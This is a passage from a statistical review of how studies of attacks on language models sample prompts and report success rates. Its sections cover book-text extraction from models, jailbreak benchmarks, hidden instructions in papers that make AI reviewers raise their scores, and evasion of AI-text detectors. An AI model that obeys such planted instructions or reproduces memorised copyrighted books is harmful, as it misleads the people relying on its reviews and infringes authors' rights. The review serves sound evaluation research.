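Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation. Coverage varied considerably between two models of similar size.

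| Book | How chosen | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | By hand | 96.3% | 58.2% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | By hand | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| *The Alchemist* | At random | 49.1% | 5.8% |
| *Catch-22* | By hand | 15.6% | 0.9% |
| *And Then There Were None* | At random | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| *Girl in Translation* | At random | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| *Drown* | By hand | 0.4% | 0.0% |

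Coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was below 2% for most of the 200 books. *Sandman Slim*, whose author is among those suing Llama's developer, Meta, was below 0.4% in every model. Cooper and colleagues argue that such differences make class actions, in which one case covers many authors, a poor fit for claims about memorisation.

Coverage also depends on how much preceding text the attacker gives the model. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of preceding text to nearly 80% with 800.

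### How the researchers chose the titles

All 200 books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 of them at random. They chose the other 100 by hand, starting with *The Great Gatsby* and books by the authors suing Meta, then adding popular novels and some academic works they liked. When they saw that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some very popular books, they added more bestsellers. This was a sensible way to find extreme cases, but it let earlier results influence which books entered the sample.

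An invented example shows why pooling the two halves is a mistake. Suppose a model has memorised more than half of the text of 25 of the 100 hand-picked books and 1 of the 100 random ones. The pooled rate is 26 in 200, or 13%. But the hand-picked books represent only themselves, while each random book represents about 2,000 of the others in the collection. The weighted estimate is therefore about 2,000 books in 200,000, or 1%, and the selection ratio in the pooled sample is about 15. Even the 1% is rough, because 1 book in a random sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate from 0.03% to 5.4%.

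Cooper and colleagues do not pool them in this way. They say that 200 books are far too few to support general claims about the collection, and that they wanted to capture its variety.

A separate experiment in the same study does estimate an average. It took ten 100-token passages from each of 4,000 randomly chosen books, and did this three times. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of these passages by the 0.1% standard. That figure is compatible with the 96.3% for *Harry Potter*, because a model that had memorised one book in 200 completely and nothing else would score 0.5%.

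Even for the same book, coverage would usually exceed the passage rate, because coverage counts a character if just one continuation containing it succeeds. A continuation of 50 tokens is roughly 200 characters long, so about 20 overlapping continuations contain any given character.

### Books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues used these results to choose most of the 13 books they tried to extract from four commercial models. If popularity makes different models memorise the same books, this choice raises the success rate on the commercial models too.

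They also selected the results. They tuned the settings for each model to recover as much text as possible, and for a given model, book and group of settings, they mostly report the single run that recovered the most, so a repeat might recover less. None of this weakens the proof that extraction is possible, because they counted only nearly exact matches of at least 100 words. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it.

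Results varied widely even among these favourable titles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. It reproduced at least 32% of three others and less of the remaining six. Extraction of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, failed at the first step on all four models.

A low percentage can also come from the model's refusals or the length of the book. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter in the main experiments, and the researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals. The 4.0% of *Harry Potter* that it produced in the main experiment is about 3,200 words. Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, a much longer book, but that is about 3,700 words.

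Ahmed and colleagues therefore decline to rank the models, saying that a fair comparison would need a much larger study under more controlled conditions. Estimating the extraction rate for books in general would also require drawing titles at random from a defined list. Recovering text from the famous books still disproves the claim that a model stores no copies of its training texts.

### Genre and popularity

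*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) provides an early comparison between genres. The researchers took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction, removed a character's name from each passage, leaving no other names, and asked models of the time to supply it. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got none right. Always guessing "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time.

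GPT-4 supplied the right name in 24.4% of passages from novels published before 1923 and 23.5% of those from science fiction and fantasy. The figure was 5.4% for horror, 3.3% for bestsellers and 2.9% for both romance and mystery. It was lowest for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain (2.0%) and for novels by Black authors (1.7%).

The differences are large, but each genre average is based on few books. The five kinds of genre fiction share 99 titles, or about 20 each if the split was even. In a group of 20, a single book on which GPT-4 scored 76%, as it did on *Harry Potter*, would raise the average by nearly 4 points. Chang and colleagues found that accuracy was higher for books whose phrases appear more often on the web. The rank correlation between accuracy and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. They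 suspect that popularity explains both the accuracy and the web copies, since people copy and quote popular books more often.

The later results from Cooper and colleagues support that explanation better than one based on genre alone. In Llama 3.1 70B, fantasy novels ranged from 96.3% for *Harry Potter* through 39.4% for *A Game of Thrones* and 4.5% for *Good Omens* to 0.1% for *Requiem for the Sun*, which entered the sample at random. Public-domain books in different genres also scored highly, with 84.2% for *Pride and Prejudice* and 90.8% for John Stuart Mill's essay *On Liberty*. These are individual cases, many of them hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an average for any genre.

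Genre can still matter in ways unrelated to popularity. *Embraced*, a randomly sampled book of Christian devotions, had coverage of 6.0% in Llama 3.1 70B, about ten times that of *Girl in Translation*. But its coverage was also 2.9% in Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books. Both models had probably learned Bible verses from other sources, so books in a genre full of quotations can look memorised even if the model was not trained on them.

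## Stratified sampling across genres and other categories

A stratified sample can supply averages for each genre, which a set of hand-picked books can't. The researcher divides the population into strata, draws items at random within each one, and combines the results, weighting each stratum by its share of the population. The court's sample of Claude logs was stratified, with 2.5 million records from each side of the filing date, and so was the sample of student answers, which came from ten bands of predicted score.

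### Choosing the categories

The researcher should be able to assign every item to a category before the attack runs. If the researcher instead sorts the outputs by genre afterwards, a refusal to write a harmful story goes under "other text" because it is not a story. The fiction category then contains only requests that the model answered, and the attack seems to succeed on nearly all fiction. Sorting by the genre of the request avoids this.

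Success rates should also differ between the categories, because stratifying by genre does not make the overall estimate more precise if an attack works equally well in every genre. Earlier results can suggest which categories to use. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-generated text against eleven attacks. For eight of the nine, performance depended more on which model had written the text than on any of the attacks. This is a good reason to stratify tests of such detectors by the model that wrote the text.

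A category can also be made a stratum because the claim is about that category. A publisher who asks how often a model reproduces novels needs a stratum of novels, even if novels are a tiny share of requests and separating them barely improves the overall estimate.

Each extra category leaves fewer items per stratum. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes software that writes test questions across combinations of chosen attributes, such as topic, difficulty and length. It guarantees each combination a minimum number of questions, equal to the total divided by the number of combinations, rounded down. Four attributes with five levels each make 625 combinations, so with 600 questions the guaranteed minimum is zero. The software also reports how many questions each combination received, so readers can see the gaps.

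### Blurred genres and labels from a model

Many texts fit more than one genre. A travel blog that recommends a hotel, for example, is partly a diary and partly a review. Stratified sampling only requires a rule, fixed in advance, that puts each item in exactly one stratum. One option is to have two people label every text and an expert settle their disagreements, as was done for the Russian test set that Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021) used in *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*. A researcher can also put mixed texts in a stratum of their own.

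Large collections usually need a model to assign the labels, and its accuracy can vary greatly by genre. Lepekhin and Sharoff tested a genre classifier on English texts, with 400 from each of ten genres. It recognised 99% of the news reports but only 35% of the instructions, and 53% of the texts it labelled as news were news reports.

Wrong labels can distort the differences between genres without biasing the overall success rate. Suppose a population contains 1,000 stories and 1,000 news reports, and an attack succeeds on 60% of the stories and 10% of the news reports. A classifier mislabels a fifth of each. The "story" stratum then holds 800 stories and 200 news reports and has a success rate of 50%, while the "news" stratum has a rate of 20%. The average of the two strata is 35%, which is correct, but the measured difference between the genres is 30 percentage points instead of 50.

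The overall estimate stays right because the researcher used the same labels to draw the sample and to calculate the shares. If people later correct the labels of the sampled items, each item should keep the weight from its original stratum. The researcher can then use the corrected labels to compare genres.

### Weighted and unweighted averages

Let *W*ₕ be the share of the population in stratum *h*, and *p*ₕ the success rate among the items sampled from it. The estimate of the target rate is

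estimate = sum of *W*ₕ × *p*ₕ over all strata

The invented population below has three genres.

| Genre | Share of outputs | Success rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Instructions | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Fiction | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Total | 100% | | 15% |

The overall rate is 15%, but the unweighted mean of the three genres is 28%. The unweighted mean is a reasonable summary for someone who cares equally about each genre, provided the author says it is unweighted.

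The accuracy of the weighted estimate depends on the accuracy of the shares. Moving one percentage point of the population from news to fiction raises the overall rate by 0.55 points. If fiction actually made up 15% of outputs, at the expense of news, the target rate would be about 18%. An error of that size in the shares would matter more than the choice between the sampling designs compared below.

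If the researcher draws *n*ₕ items at random from each stratum, the variance of the estimate is approximately

variance = sum of *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ over all strata

The square root of the variance is the standard error. The formula leaves out the finite population correction.

### Dividing the sample between strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the population. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of items. Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, takes more items from strata that are large or have widely varying outcomes. For success rates, it makes *n*ₕ, the number of items sampled from stratum *h*, proportional to *W*ₕ × √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)), where *W*ₕ is the stratum's share of the population and *p*ₕ is its success rate.

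The Neyman rule follows from the variance formula. Each stratum contributes *a*ₕ/*n*ₕ to the variance, where *a*ₕ is *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ). One more item in a stratum lowers its contribution by about *a*ₕ/*n*ₕ². If that reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving an item to the first from the second would reduce the total variance. The best allocation therefore makes the reductions equal, so *n*ₕ must be proportional to the square root of *a*ₕ. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives this derivation and shows that proportional allocation minimises a bound on the error that holds however much outcomes vary within each stratum. Proportional allocation is therefore a natural choice when the researcher knows nothing about that variation.

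With 600 outputs from the invented population, the designs compare as follows. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Design | News | Instructions | Fiction | Standard error, overall | Standard error, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 360 | about 180 | about 60 | 1.46 | about 6.3 |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1.30 | 3.5 |
| Proportional | 360 | 180 | 60 | 1.29 | 6.3 |
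| Neyman | 262 | 240 | 98 | 1.22 | 4.9 |

Proportional allocation gives a more precise estimate than a simple random sample because it fixes how many items each genre supplies. The variance of a single outcome is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, of which 0.027 comes from differences between the genres' success rates. Proportional allocation eliminates that part, or 21% of the total. A simple random sample would need about 760 outputs to match it. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) cites the textbook theorem that proportional allocation has the smaller variance when the sample is a small part of the population. The advantage disappears if every stratum has the same average.

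Sampling the same number of outputs from each genre can give a less precise estimate than a simple random sample. Suppose one genre made up 90% of outputs and two others 5% each, and the attack succeeded 20% of the time in all three. With 600 sampled outputs, the standard error of the overall success rate would be 2.6 percentage points under equal allocation and 1.6 under simple random sampling, because equal allocation would take two-thirds of the sample from the two genres that make up only a tenth of outputs.

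In the three-genre example, the choice of allocation hardly affects the precision of the overall estimate, but the standard error of the fiction rate is 3.5 points under equal allocation and 6.3 under proportional allocation. A study that compares genres should therefore lean towards equal allocation, and one that reports only an overall rate should lean towards proportional or Neyman allocation.

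Neyman allocation is difficult in practice because it depends on the success rates that the study is trying to measure. Researchers can estimate these rates from a small pilot, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that a small pilot can make the result less efficient than an even split. Suppose the pilot takes ten outputs from each genre, and the true success rate in news is 5%. The pilot then has a 60% chance of finding no successes in news. When that happens, the estimated variation in news is zero, so the rule samples no more news, and the final estimate is around 12% instead of 15%. Setting a minimum sample for every stratum prevents this. *TS-Neyman* instead treats the variation in each stratum as uncertain and adjusts the allocation as results arrive.

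The gains in practice can be modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared allocations on a test of general knowledge divided into five strata. Equal and proportional allocation each had a mean squared error 91% as large as that of a simple random sample. An approximate Neyman rule, guided by a smaller model, lowered this to about 84%. The gains are larger in the invented example, where the corresponding figures are 80%, 79% and 70%, because its genres differ so much.

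A similar rule applies when a model judges every output and people check some. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that varying the checking rate between strata saves the most human work when the model predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others, especially if the well-predicted strata are large. In one of its examples, with two strata of 500 items each, the model explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in one stratum and 30% in the other. If ratings vary equally in both, the square-root rule calls for almost twice as many human checks in the poorly predicted stratum.

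### When a simple random sample does nearly as well

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) compared stratified and simple random sampling. They measured social bias rather than attacks, but the sampling problem is the same. Eight models responded to 200 statements about stereotypes, each presented in 360 prompt templates from 18 categories. Each model's reference score was its average over all 72,000 combinations of statement and template. The researchers then repeatedly drew 200 responses per model and checked how far the resulting score was from the reference.

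| Way of drawing 200 responses | Average error, in points | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| All from one template | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Simple random sample | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Stratified by category | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from using many templates instead of one. Stratification reduced the error slightly further but made the ranking of the models slightly less accurate. Gan and colleagues conclude that their results support broad coverage and do not show that stratified samples are better in general.

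The design may explain part of this result. The stratified sample used one template from each category, or 18 in all, while a random draw of 200 combinations would include about 150 different templates. If wording affects the answers, using one template per category adds an error that can offset the benefit of balancing the categories. Every draw also used the same items for all eight models, so differences in difficulty between categories would partly cancel when the models were compared.

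A simple random sample is a sensible default when no small category needs its own estimate. The researcher does not have to know the strata in advance or calculate weights, and a reader can check the result by division.

### Proportional draws by type of harm

Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, used proportional allocation to test four models against jailbreaks. For each type of attack, they drew 200 questions from a public collection of 21,000 harmful questions in six categories, so that each category had the same share of the sample as of the collection. The resulting averages represent the collection without further weighting, though the collection may not match what real attackers ask.

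The category results are much less precise. The highest rate was 21.42%, for GPT-4 on questions about malicious use, and several others were 10.71%. These percentages match 6 and 3 successes in 28 questions. If 28 is the right denominator, the 95% interval for the highest rate runs from about 10% to 40%. Across the four models, a statistical test still found differences between categories that chance is unlikely to explain.

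The models' average attack success rates are hard to compare because they do not all cover the same attacks, a problem the stratified draw could not prevent. Downey-Webb and colleagues call Llama 2 the most secure model, with an average of 3.4% across four attacks, although GPT-3.5 averaged 1.25% across two. On human-written jailbreaks, the only attack they list for all four models, the rates were 1.5% for Llama 2 and 2.0% for GPT-3.5, a difference of one success in 200 questions.

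The judge's errors probably matter more than any of this. Its verdicts matched people's only 72% of the time on average, while the models' average success rates were 7% or less.

### Ten prompts per category

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead used ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of forbidden request, 160 in all. Chouldechova and colleagues later found that some of these prompts were harmless. Using equal numbers covers rare categories as thoroughly as common ones, but ten prompts give only a very rough estimate for each category. If an attack succeeds on 8 of the 10, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Averaging over several models makes the result steadier for those ten prompts, but adds little information about other prompts in the category.

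Even that interval assumes that the prompts were drawn at random, but Chu and colleagues picked some by hand from earlier collections and had a language model write others, which people then screened. Survey researchers would call this a quota sample, because it fixes the number of prompts in each category without drawing them at random within it. The selection of prompts within a category could therefore bias its success rate by an unknown amount.

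Giving each category equal weight strongly affects the overall rate. Without a jailbreak, the eight models complied with an average of 41% of the prompts. Six categories, including political activities and adult content, had compliance rates between 78% and 94%, while the other ten averaged about 15%. If those six categories made up 10% of real forbidden requests, a hypothetical figure, the overall rate would be about 22%.

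The overall average also combines opposite effects. When jailbreaks were added, the average success rate fell in the six categories with high compliance, for example from 86% to 67% for political activities, but rose in the other ten, for example from 6% to 38% for hate and harassment. The rate may have fallen partly because some jailbreaks disguise a request so thoroughly that weaker models can't understand it. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the adult-content prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model has little reason to refuse that request, so a jailbreak can do little to increase compliance and can easily make the answer worse.

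### Balanced and unfiltered samples of papers

Two studies tested hidden instructions that tell AI reviewers to be positive, but they sampled papers differently. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) aimed for 300 papers from each of three conferences and ended up with 898. Within each conference, they balanced the sample by decision and then by research field. For ICLR 2025, they took similar numbers of rejected papers, posters, spotlights and oral presentations.

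About three-quarters of their ICLR 2025 sample therefore consists of accepted papers. This lets researchers study the small group chosen for oral presentation, but an unweighted success rate does not represent all submissions to the conference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds on 40% of rejected papers and 20% of accepted ones. The balanced sample would give a success rate of 25%, but if 70% of submissions are rejected, the true rate is 34%.

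The researchers then measured the attack only on papers that the AI reviewer had scored below 8 out of 10 without it. This filter changed the balance between the conferences differently for each reviewer. The table shows the share of these papers whose score rose. The paper counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Conference | GPT-4o-mini: papers | Score rose | Qwen3.5-9B: papers | Score rose |
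|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 84 | 96.4% | 88 | 78.4% |
| ICLR 2023 | 209 | 91.9% | 19 | 52.6% |
| ICLR 2025 | 178 | 25.8% | 28 | 35.7% |
| All papers pooled | 471 | 67.7% | 135 | 65.9% |
| Mean of the three conferences | | 71.4% | | 55.6% |

The two reviewers' rates are 16 points apart when each conference gets equal weight, but pooling the papers makes the reviewers look almost equally easy to manipulate. Two-thirds of the papers left for Qwen3.5-9B come from NeurIPS 2022, where the attack worked best, compared with fewer than a fifth for GPT-4o-mini. The pooled rate therefore reflects both how easily a reviewer is manipulated and how generously it initially scored each conference's papers. The equal-weight comparison is fairer but less precise, since it gives a third of the weight to just 19 papers for Qwen3.5-9B. The papers left for each reviewer also differ within each conference.

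Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, drew a simple random sample of 100 ICLR 2025 submissions, without filtering by topic, field or decision. Even without weighting, their success rates estimate those for all submissions to that conference. With the most effective of their fixed instructions, one AI reviewer, DeepSeek-Chat, raised its rating by at least two points for 96% of the papers (95% interval about 90% to 98%).

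A sample of 100 is less useful for comparing kinds of paper. Zhou and colleagues split it afterwards by human rating and by length, and found that their attacks worked across the range of both, except for a fixed instruction that had little effect on GPT-5. Such a split can reveal large differences, but smaller ones would be hard to see. With five groups of 20 papers, a success rate of 50% in one group would have a confidence interval from about 30% to 70%. The sample would also contain very few oral presentations, whereas the balanced design used by Li, Xiong and colleagues included about 75.

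### Attacks on genre classifiers

Lepekhin and Sharoff also ran an early test of an attack on genre classification. Their attack replaced words in a text with similar ones until the classifier assigned the wrong genre. It succeeded on about 36% of English texts and 51% of Russian ones.

Much of that gap may come from the denominator. The researchers tried the attack only on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, but the percentages appear to count all texts. In a separate experiment, they altered wrongly labelled texts so that the classifier would label them correctly, and their results imply about 680 such texts in English and 550 in Russian. If these were all the misclassified texts, the original attack succeeded on about 78% of the English texts it was tried on and 83% of the Russian ones. The gap would fall from 15 points to about 5, because the classifier was right more often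 in Russian, so there were more Russian texts to attack.

The study compares genres by the number of words changed in a successful attack. In English, the median was 3 for reviews, 5.5 for encyclopaedic articles, 19 for fiction and 26 for legal texts. These medians leave out failed attacks, so a genre could have a low median even if attacks failed on most of its texts and succeeded only on the easiest ones.

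Genre was also mixed up with topic. The training texts for news and argument dealt heavily with international politics, for example, so the classifier could learn the topic instead of the style. Lepekhin and Sharoff suggest that reviews and encyclopaedic articles were easy to attack because topic had influenced them more. Which genres were easiest to attack also differed between languages. Personal writing took a median of 18 changed words in English but 6 in Russian, while promotional texts took 12 in English and 25 in Russian. The figures therefore describe these particular collections of texts better than they describe genres in general.

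### AI-text detectors by genre

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest set of genre results for AI-text detectors. The researchers sampled about 2,000 human-written documents from each of eight sources, including news, books, recipes, poetry and film reviews. This amounts to equal allocation across genres. Eleven language models then wrote matching texts, which the researchers altered with eleven simple attacks, producing more than six million texts.

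The table shows how often three detectors recognised GPT-4's texts before any attack, with a target false positive rate of 5% on human texts.

| Source | RoBERTa (trained on GPT-2) | GPTZero | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 28.7% | 100% | 96.5% |
| News | 41.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Reddit | 25.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% |
| Reviews | 38.7% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Wikipedia | 33.2% | 97.5% | 96.3% |

The detector RADAR recognised an average of 75% of the AI-generated texts across the five sources, but almost none of the reviews. If half the AI-generated texts on a website were reviews and the rest came equally from the other four sources, RADAR would recognise about 47% of them. Dugan and colleagues attribute such gaps to the detectors' training data.

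The table of attack results pools the genres. Replacing some letters with look-alikes lowered RADAR's overall detection rate from 70.9% to 59.3%, a fall of 11.6 points. RADAR detected few reviews even before the attack, so its rate for that genre could not fall much, and the average fall in the other seven genres was probably about 13 points.

Pooling also gives some language models more weight than others. The six openly downloadable models each wrote four texts per document and the other five wrote two, so the open models supply 71% of the unattacked texts. GPTZero recognised 66.5% of all these texts, but averaged 92% on the six models tuned for conversation. The 92% figure is more relevant to a teacher worried about chatbots of that period, while the pooled figure is more relevant to someone worried about every kind of model in the collection.

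The number of texts can make genre results look more precise than they are. According to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition based on RAID, the test set starts from 200 human documents per source. Each document leads to 34 unattacked AI texts with the same title, or 6,800 texts per genre. If a detector recognised half of them, treating the texts as independent would give a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points. If texts with the same title always got the same verdict, the margin would be 6.9 points. Resampling whole titles would give an estimate of the actual margin, which lies between these two values.

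*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes RAID as representing the language models and attacks available at its release in 2024, and warns that newer, more human-like text may be harder to detect. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reused RAID's attacks but applied them to human texts as well. When only the AI texts were altered, the detector seemed to improve in 22 of the 99 combinations of detector and attack. When the human texts were altered too, 39 combinations became significantly worse. Some attacks made human writing look artificial, and detectors set to flag 1% of human texts wrongly flagged up to 98% of them. A test that reports detector performance by genre should therefore apply the attack to both human and AI texts within each genre.

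In a newer comparison, the effect of genre varied by detector. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested three detectors on how-to articles, Wikipedia, Reddit, research papers and peer reviews. A RoBERTa-based detector separated human and AI texts perfectly in all five genres (AUC 1.000). Another, which compares the sequence of events in a text, had an AUC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.577 on how-to articles, 0.393 on peer reviews and 0.385 on research papers. The study suggests that technical writing hides events by turning verbs into nouns, such as "analysis" for "analyse". The third detector showed the opposite pattern, with its best result (0.755) on research papers.

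Without an attack, the RoBERTa detector scored perfectly in all five genres. Its overall score fell to 95% under paraphrasing and to 59% when an attack replaced some letters with look-alikes. The overall score does not show whether replacing letters worked equally well in every genre, and neither do the unattacked scores, since they were all the same.

### Weighting after the sample is drawn

Researchers who did not stratify in advance can post-stratify. They calculate the success rate in each category of the completed sample, then weight the rates by the categories' known shares of the population. In the three-genre example, a simple random sample of 600 might by chance contain 340 news items, 185 instructions and 75 pieces of fiction. If the success rate within each genre exactly matches the rate in the population, the sample has 99 successes, or 16.5%. Post-stratification brings the estimate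 back to 15%.

In large samples, post-stratification is nearly as precise as proportional allocation. Its standard error in the example is about 1.30 points, compared with 1.29. But it can't add outputs to a genre that has too few in the sample. A genre that makes up 0.5% of the population would supply about three of the 600 outputs and has a 5% chance of supplying none. Researchers often merge such a genre with a similar one, which works well only if the two genres' success rates are also similar.

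The researcher should choose the categories before seeing the results. With enough ways to divide a sample, some will raise the overall rate and others will lower it, so a researcher who chose afterward could keep the most convenient one.

### Selection within a stratum and missing genres

Weighting corrects the mix of genres but not selection within a genre, such as a provider's preference for successful outputs in both news and fiction. Using finer categories helps only if they explain the provider's choices. Splitting fiction into crime and romance, for instance, does not help if the provider picked the most striking stories of each kind.

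A stratum with no outputs has no success rate to weight. Suppose the provider in the three-genre example releases no fiction. News and instructions contribute 9 percentage points to the overall rate, and fiction could contribute anything from 0 to 10, so the overall rate is between 9% and 19%. Rescaling the weights of the two remaining genres to add up to 100% gives 10%, which is the success rate for outputs other than fiction. Using that rate for all outputs assumes that the attack works no better on fiction, but in this example its success rate on fiction is six times as high.

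## What a report on an attack should disclose

Readers can correct an attack success rate for uneven sampling or missing outputs only if the report includes the numbers needed to do so. Most of these are counts that the researchers already have.

### One invented study, reported twice

Suppose researchers test an attack on a commercial chatbot and report only that it succeeded 34% of the time. That figure is correct for the answers they scored, but a reader can't tell which answers those were. The following counts, invented for this example, show what a full report of the same study would include.

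| Step | Fiction | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the collection | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Drawn at random and tried once | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Blocked by the provider | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Answered | 380 | 340 | 720 |
| Removed for being under 20 words | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Scored | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Successful | 150 | 20 | 170 |

The researchers would also explain that they wanted to measure how often the attack works on one try, across all 5,000 requests, against the chatbot with its filter on. They would say that they chose the two genres and the random draw in advance, but that after seeing the results they decided to remove short answers because most looked like refusals. They would add that they later scored the removed answers and found no successes.

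With those answers restored, the success rate is 170 in 720, or 24%. Counting blocked attempts as failures, which suits a claim about the deployed chatbot, lowers it to 170 in 800, or 21%. Fiction supplied half of the attempts but makes up a fifth of the collection. Weighting the two genres by their share of the collection gives 0.2 × 37.5% + 0.8 × 5% = 11.5%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The 34% figure was about three times this estimate, which corresponds to a selection ratio of about 4.

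### What to disclose, and why

Authors should name the population they want to describe and the sampling frame they drew from. Otherwise readers will apply the reported rate to whatever population they have in mind. A dataset's name may not be enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a 2,100-question Chinese version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. The developers of this version removed questions with highly sensitive keywords to get past the filters of commercial models. A model's good results on it are therefore weak evidence of how the model handles the most sensitive questions.

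A report should give the number of outputs at each step, from all attempts to scored outputs, so that readers can see where outputs dropped out and choose a different denominator. In the invented study, 300 of the 800 attempts were not included in the final calculation.

Authors should state every exclusion rule and whether they fixed it before seeing the results, since a rule chosen afterwards may have been chosen for its effect on those results. A late rule can still be reasonable, for example if some files turn out to be corrupted. Reporting the rate with and without the exclusion lets readers see how much the exclusion changes it.

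Readers can check the overall estimate if the report gives the inclusion probabilities and weights. Here a fiction request had a 40% chance of selection and any other request had a 10% chance, so the weights are 2.5 and 10. Authors who picked prompts by hand should say so, because no weighting can make such a sample representative.

Results for each category let readers with a different mix of requests estimate their own overall rate. If half the requests to another service were fiction, the same genre rates would give an overall rate of 21%. Counts matter as well as percentages because the uncertainty in a rate depends on the number of attempts. A 5% rate has a 95% interval from about 3% to 8% if it comes from 20 successes in 400 attempts, but from 0.1% to 25% if it comes from 1 in 20.

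Finally, authors should report how many outputs are missing, why, and how they counted them. A reader who knows how many of the 80 blocked attempts fall in each genre can calculate worst-case bounds of 11.5% and 24.5% for the chatbot without its filter.

A report should also disclose whether the researchers chose the attack on the same prompts they used to measure it, and how often the judge agreed with people. Both affect how far readers can trust the reported successes.

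### What reviews of current practice found

Beyer and colleagues report that common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use just part of them. They cite studies with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. They calculate that even with 150 attempts, 75 of them successful, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

Researchers cut datasets down to save computing time, to concentrate on harder examples or to remove poor prompts. A random cut made to save time doesn't bias the measured attack success rate, but a preference for hard examples does. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers document the selection poorly or not at all, so readers often can't tell which kind of cut was made. They recommend using the full dataset where possible. Where that would take too much computing time, they suggest that dataset creators define a small standard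 subset.

A report should also disclose technical settings. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on one model with several reasonable setups, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the success rate fell to 47%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Later researchers can seldom repair a faulty comparison unless the original team kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not detailed enough. A file with one row per attempt, like the redacted records planned for *BioDisclose*, would let researchers redo many of these analyses.

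Developers' reports have similar gaps. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total. It comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.2% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640).

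### Existing reporting standards

Medicine has had a standard for reporting studies of diagnostic tests since 2003. The updated version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items that every study of a test's accuracy should report. As in the earlier comparison with medical screening, the test corresponds to an automatic judge and the patient's true disease status to a careful human verdict.

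STARD calls for a diagram showing how many participants remained at each stage. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* recommends the same template for dental research and says it should show indeterminate results, missing data and departures from the planned protocol. STARD also requires a table of test results against true disease status. The equivalent for attacks is a table of the judge's verdicts against people's, which readers need in order to correct for verification bias.

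The closest equivalent for AI is STREAM, a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. If a developer used only part of a longer test, the report earns full credit only if it gives the size of the original test and explains how the developer chose the subset.

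| Disclosure | STARD 2015 | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Target population and sampling frame | Required: eligibility, setting, dates and type of sample | Partly: the capability and threat the test addresses, and how any subset was chosen |
| Counts at each step | Required, as a flow diagram | Partly: items used and items in the original test |
| Exclusion rules and their timing | Partly: eligibility rules, and whether cut-offs were set in advance | Partly: treatment of ambiguous questions, and whether score thresholds were set in advance |
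| Inclusion probabilities and weights | Not listed | Partly: unequal weights used in scoring |
| Results and counts per category | Partly: test results by disease status, and any analysis of variation in accuracy | Not listed |
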